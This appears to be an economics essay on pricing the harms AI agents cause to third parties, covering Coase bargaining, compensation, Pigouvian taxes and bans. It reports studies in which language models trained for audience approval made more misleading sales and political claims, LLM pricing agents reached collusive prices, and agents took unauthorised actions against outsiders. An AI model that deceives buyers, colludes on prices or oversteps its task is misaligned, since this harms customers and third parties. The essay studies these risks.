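Social media can harm people by making life worse for anyone who leaves. In experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted an average of about $59 to leave TikTok by themselves, but would have paid about $28 for everyone to leave. Being off TikTok was therefore worth about $87 more to a student if the others were off it too. For Instagram, students wanted about $47 to leave by themselves and would have paid about $10 for everyone to leave, a difference of about $57.

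An agent advising each student separately would tell them all to stay. That advice would be right for each student, but everyone who stayed would make leaving worse for the rest. Part of the $59 may reflect people's general tendency to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but that tendency can't explain why users would pay to make a product disappear.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of training language models to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, sell electronics, campaign for political candidates and post about the news. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in the version shown here, on the audience's reasons as well. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products,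 candidates and stories for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Job | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
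| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The share of flagged messages rose in five cases out of six, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Llama's news posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require falsehood. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly won more often, so competition probably doesn't explain the whole increase in flagged messages.

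Most of the changes are small. Llama's training added about three misleading pitches per thousand, though a shop that sent ten million pitches a day would send about 32,000 more misleading ones. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou didn't test whether the false claims caused this preference. The people at risk are the customers whose choices the model learned from. They chose between pitches without knowing which claims were true, so training on their preferences didn't reward accuracy.

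Buyers can lose even when nobody misleads them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish and colleagues, describes experiments in which language models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. Avoiding a price war seems to have been part of the reason for the high prices.

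Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $20, to 100 customers a day who would pay up to $40. If both charge $40, each makes $1,000 a day. One shop's agent could cut its price to $39 and make $1,900 for a day, but the other shop would respond, and both would end up charging $21 and making $50 a day. An agent that looks more than a day ahead will leave the price at $40. The customers then pay $1,900 a day more than they would under competition, even though no one has made an agreement.

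Simpler programs can reach the same result. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews research in which programs that learned separately by trial and error settled on high prices without communicating. The stability of those prices depended on timing and on what each program could observe. The paper also cites 2026 work in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learned tactics that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

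A target of dollar-weighted welfare would not discourage the shops' agents from raising the price. The customers' $1,900 goes to the shops, so the total stays the same. The total falls only if the higher price leads some people to go without a kettle.

Competition could eventually leave people out altogether. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, built a small economy of farms run by language models. Each farm grows hops or barley, trades for the other crop to brew beer, and divides the beer between people and investment in new farms. A farm that gives people half its beer invests half as much as one that gives them nothing. If the two kinds start in equal numbers and brew the same amount, the farms that give nothing will take about two-thirds of the new land.

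In Chassang's simulations, farms whose principles required only sharing soon died out. Sharing lasted longer when farms also refused to trade with those that didn't share. It lasted longest when they did both only while they had a large enough majority. These results depend on each farm being able to read the other's principles before trading, which a real company's agent might not be able to do.

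In 2026 tests, some agents took unauthorised actions against outsiders while pursuing their assigned tasks, and Chassang's paper opens with one such attack. The companies running the tests didn't want the attacks, so in Korinek and Balwit's terms, both direct and social alignment failed. The incidents therefore don't show that aiming at a user's preferences leads to attacks on outsiders.

### Who starts with the right

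Putting a price on the tenant's sleep requires deciding who has to pay. In most versions of the party example so far, the user has had a legal right to make noise. Suppose the law gives the tenant a right to quiet instead.

| Who holds the right | What the holder would accept | What the other side would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | At least $1,000 | $200 | Party |
| The tenant | $1,200 | $1,000 | Quiet |

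Nobody's tastes or income have changed, and bargaining is free in both cases. Even so, the law decides the outcome.

Kaldor's test can't be used to decide which law is better, because switching from either one to the other fails the test. If the law already allows the party, the tenant's $200 wouldn't compensate the user for losing it, and if the law already protects quiet, the user's $1,000 wouldn't compensate the tenant.

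It is easier to ask people what they would pay than what they would accept, since many refuse to name a sum for giving something up. If developers therefore built an agent that compared only willingness to pay, it would hold the party in both cases, and so would treat the tenant as having no right to quiet even where the law granted one.

The gap between the two amounts is often large. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people asked, on average, for about seven times what they would pay. The ratio was about three for ordinary goods and about ten for public goods and for health and safety. In 2014 Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found an overall ratio of about 3.3 across 76 studies, using an average that gives extreme answers less influence. The tenant's ratio of six is high but not unusual for a dispute over noise and sleep.

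Some of the gap comes from confusion about how the bidding works. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that the gap disappeared for coffee mugs after they carefully trained people in the procedure. Agents that bargain every day might remove that part. Another part comes from the lack of good substitutes for some things, such as a person's lungs.

The user's agent could therefore offer a substitute. If the tenant would be just as happy in a quiet hotel that cost $150, the tenant doesn't need to hold out for $1,200. American wetlands law works similarly. According to Deryugina and colleagues, developers received permits to damage about 24,000 acres between 1993 and 2000 and in return spent over $1 billion creating, restoring or protecting about 42,000 acres elsewhere. The exchange might still have left the birds that lived on the original 24,000 acres worse off.

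Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional, and leaves open whether agents should correct people's reluctance to sell or represent it faithfully. Correcting it would be a serious step, because an agent that decided the tenant's "real" price was $300 could sell a night's quiet for $700, a price its own user had refused. If the tenant asks for $1,200 because they have little cash and could lose their job after a bad night, there is no bias to correct.

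### When money can't put the harm right

Compensation can't help someone who is dead. People do accept small risks of death for money, as when someone takes a roofing job because it pays better than painting indoors. But there may be a level of risk above which no sum would be enough for them to accept it.

Suppose being alive with her present income is worth 1 to a woman and being dead is worth 0. Money could make her life somewhat better, but no amount could raise its value above 1.25. She will accept a chance *p* of death in return for a payment only if

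$$(1-p) \times 1.25 \ge 1$$

so she will refuse any risk above 20%, even for a billion dollars. The price she puts on a 1 in 10,000 risk is of no use in deciding whether to expose her to a 1 in 4 risk.

The philosopher John Broome raised a further difficulty in 1978, which arises even if everyone's risk is small. Suppose a project will kill exactly one of 10,000 people, and each would accept $1,000 for the risk. Then $10 million seems to cover the harm. But if people knew in advance who would die, no payment would satisfy that person, so the project looks acceptable only because nobody knows who the victim is. A defender can reply that all 10,000 thought the bargain worth making when they made it. This is a good reply when people have actually agreed to the risk, which third parties haven't done.

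A harm can also be too large for the person responsible to pay for. Let *q* be the chance of an accident, *H* the damage and *A* everything the responsible firm owns. Even if a court always finds the firm liable, the most it can expect to pay is

$$q \times \min(H, A)$$

Suppose a firm worth $2 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion that does $100 million of damage. The expected harm is $100,000, so a $30,000 safety valve that prevented the explosion would be worth buying. But the firm can't pay more than the $2 million it is worth, so its expected loss is only $2,000, and an agent looking after its money would advise against buying the valve.

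Compulsory insurance can fix this. An insurer covering the full $100 million would charge about $100,000 without the valve and very little with it, as long as it could check that the firm had installed one. Insurers can do this for chemical tanks, but would struggle with a new AI system whose failures nobody has seen before. The problem also grows as AI systems become more capable, because a powerful agent could let a firm worth $2 million do damage that only a much bigger company could have done before.

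Bargaining is difficult when there are many victims, even if everyone's valuations are known. Suppose 1,000 residents would each gain $30 if a factory installed a filter costing $10,000. Each can hope that the other 999 will pay for it. Deryugina and colleagues cite a proof by Ellingsen and Paltseva that the Coase theorem strictly holds only for two parties, because larger groups have this kind of coordination problem.

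Governments sometimes bargain on behalf of third parties who are harmed. A French state-owned potash mine put salt into the Rhine for decades, damaging Dutch farms and drinking water. Under a 1972 agreement, the Netherlands paid 34% of the cost of reducing the pollution, more than the 30% paid by France, the main polluter. This arrangement lasted until a revision in 1991, after which the polluting countries paid about 91%.

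A tax avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't require anyone to find the victims or persuade them to agree. If a van's fumes do 2 cents of harm to each of 500 people, a city can charge the van's owner $10 without knowing who those people are. But the city needs a good estimate of the harm. If a chemical causes cancer thirty years later, officials may learn the right charge only after the company responsible has closed.

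### Why firms might fail to slow down together

AI agents could make it easy to organise large groups of people, so it matters whether bargaining would work if there were no transaction costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that it can still fail. In its model, firms replace workers with AI, and the people who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every firm in the industry.

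Their illustrative example, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, has seven firms. AI does a task for $30, so automating it saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. The firms share sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only $5 of that. The cost of fitting AI into the next task rises by $1 for every percentage point of tasks the firm has already automated.

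A firm acting alone automates 65% of its tasks, stopping when the next task would cost $65 to integrate. To maximize their combined profit, the firms would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

| What the firms do | Gain in profit per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| All seven automate 35% | $6.13 each |
| All seven automate 65% | $1.63 each |
| Six automate 35% and one automates 65% | $4.63 for each of the six, $10.63 for the one |

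Workers are also worse off when the firms automate 65%. But each firm earns more by automating 65% whatever the others do, so a non-binding promise to stop at 35% wouldn't hold. A binding pact among six firms would not solve the problem either. The six would automate 40% and gain $4.75 per task, while the seventh would gain $9.13 by staying out, more than the $6.13 it would get by joining.

Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can reduce the damage by raising severance pay, because laid-off workers who get more severance spend more. But rival firms suffer most of the lost sales, and they aren't part of those negotiations. Better AI makes the problem worse in the model. If AI also raises output per task, each firm automates more to take sales from the others, but these gains cancel out when they all do it.

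Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go too far in concluding that the obstacle is the firms' incentives rather than the cost of negotiating. The Coase theorem assumes that courts enforce deals, and their paper assumes that rival firms can't observe or verify one another's automation, which rules out enforceable deals. Economists usually count the difficulty of monitoring the other side as a transaction cost. If agents could inspect payrolls and hold deposits in escrow, as Krier hopes, a pact among all seven firms might hold once signed. Getting the seventh firm to sign would still be difficult, and competition authorities might object to an agreement among rivals to protect their profits.

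The paper's remedy is also a price. A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they do to others. Here it would be $30 per automated task, the part of the $35 that falls on rivals. Each firm would then stop automating at 35% without needing to trust the others. Unlike a rival, a tax office can demand payroll records, but it would still have to estimate how much displaced workers cut their spending. If they moved to better-paid jobs and spent more, the right policy under the model would be a subsidy.

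### What Krier leaves to the state

Krier accepts that agents can do little about someone who intends to release a pathogen, because that person isn't looking for a deal. If a discovery let one person threaten civilisation, he would want the state to prohibit its use rather than let people bargain over it. His agents would also have to refuse to help with fraud, contract killing or attacks on a hospital's computers, so he relies on limits for ordinary serious crimes too.

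Paying people not to harm others would encourage threats. If a government paid a man $1 million not to release a pathogen, other people would have a reason to acquire one. Making him liable for damages would be no better, since he might be dead or have no money left to pay them.

Risks that people take for good reasons are harder to deal with. Suppose a laboratory developing vaccines has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill a million people. That is an average of ten deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a regulator could charge the laboratory $100 million a year and let it decide whether the research was worth that much.

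The charge gives the laboratory a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't come close to covering the $10 trillion of harm that an actual leak would do on the same valuation. The estimate of the risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because such leaks are too rare to measure their frequency directly. A regulator could reasonably forbid the most dangerous experiments and charge for the rest. Krier's exception leaves open how likely a catastrophe has to be before the state should step in.

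### Bans can misprice too

Krier's best reply is that bans are crude, because they treat trivial harms like intolerable ones and essential trips like frivolous ones. When his former neighbourhood in London closed its roads to cars at certain times, taxi drivers and local shops suffered along with people who could easily have taken another route. He would have let the taxis pay to drive through. Airlines can't tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild one, so they make a single rule about nuts for everybody.

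A ban in effect sets an unlimited price on harm above its threshold and a price of zero on harm below it. Suppose a host would pay $5,000 to hold an anniversary party for her parents, and the tenant would accept $1,200 to tolerate the noise. A strict ban on noise would prevent a possible gain of $3,800 and leave the tenant without the money. If the ban applied only after eleven, the tenant would get nothing for noise at half past ten.

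The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when a charge does better than a limit. In a simple version of his model, a regulator has to choose one or the other without knowing exactly how much people value the harmful activity. Let σ be the typical size of the regulator's error, *b* the rate at which the value of one more unit falls as people do more, and *d* the rate at which the harm from one more unit rises. On average, the charge beats the limit by

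$$\frac{\sigma^2 (b - d)}{2b^2}$$

If σ is $20 and *b* is $10, a charge is better by $16 when *d* is $2 and worse by $80 when *d* is $50. With a charge, people who want to do the activity more than expected will do more of it. This is fine if each extra unit does about as much harm as the last, as with one more van on a busy road, but dangerous if the harm climbs steeply, as when an eleventh tonne of waste kills the fish in a river that can absorb ten.

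Weitzman assumed that the regulator can collect the charge and that people can pay it. Without those assumptions, the case for limits applies to more harms.

| Harm | Better tool | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fumes from one more van | Charge | Each van adds about the same harm, and the city needn't find the victims |
| Music on an occasional evening | Payment to the neighbour | The neighbour can name a price, and the host can afford it |
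| False claims in advertising | Limit | Customers who don't know about the lie can't ask for payment |
| An explosion costing more than the firm owns | Safety rules and compulsory insurance | The firm can't pay for the damage |
| Release of a pathogen | Ban | No payment could repair the harm |

A false claim about a watch case does little harm to each buyer, and a regulator could fine the seller for it. But a fine works as a price only if the seller is free to decide that the lie is worth the money, and hardly anyone wants regulators to sell permission to deceive. Honest sellers would also lose nothing under an outright ban on such claims.

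A city could combine the two tools to deal with the party. The tenant loses some sleep after one party but could lose a job if it happened every night, so the harm rises steeply as parties become more frequent. The city could give tenants a right to quiet, let them sell it on a few nights a month, and forbid loud music on the others. The tenant could then turn down $1,000 for a night and accept $1,300, but couldn't end up selling every night to pay the rent. People who think adults should be free to sell every night would object to the cap.
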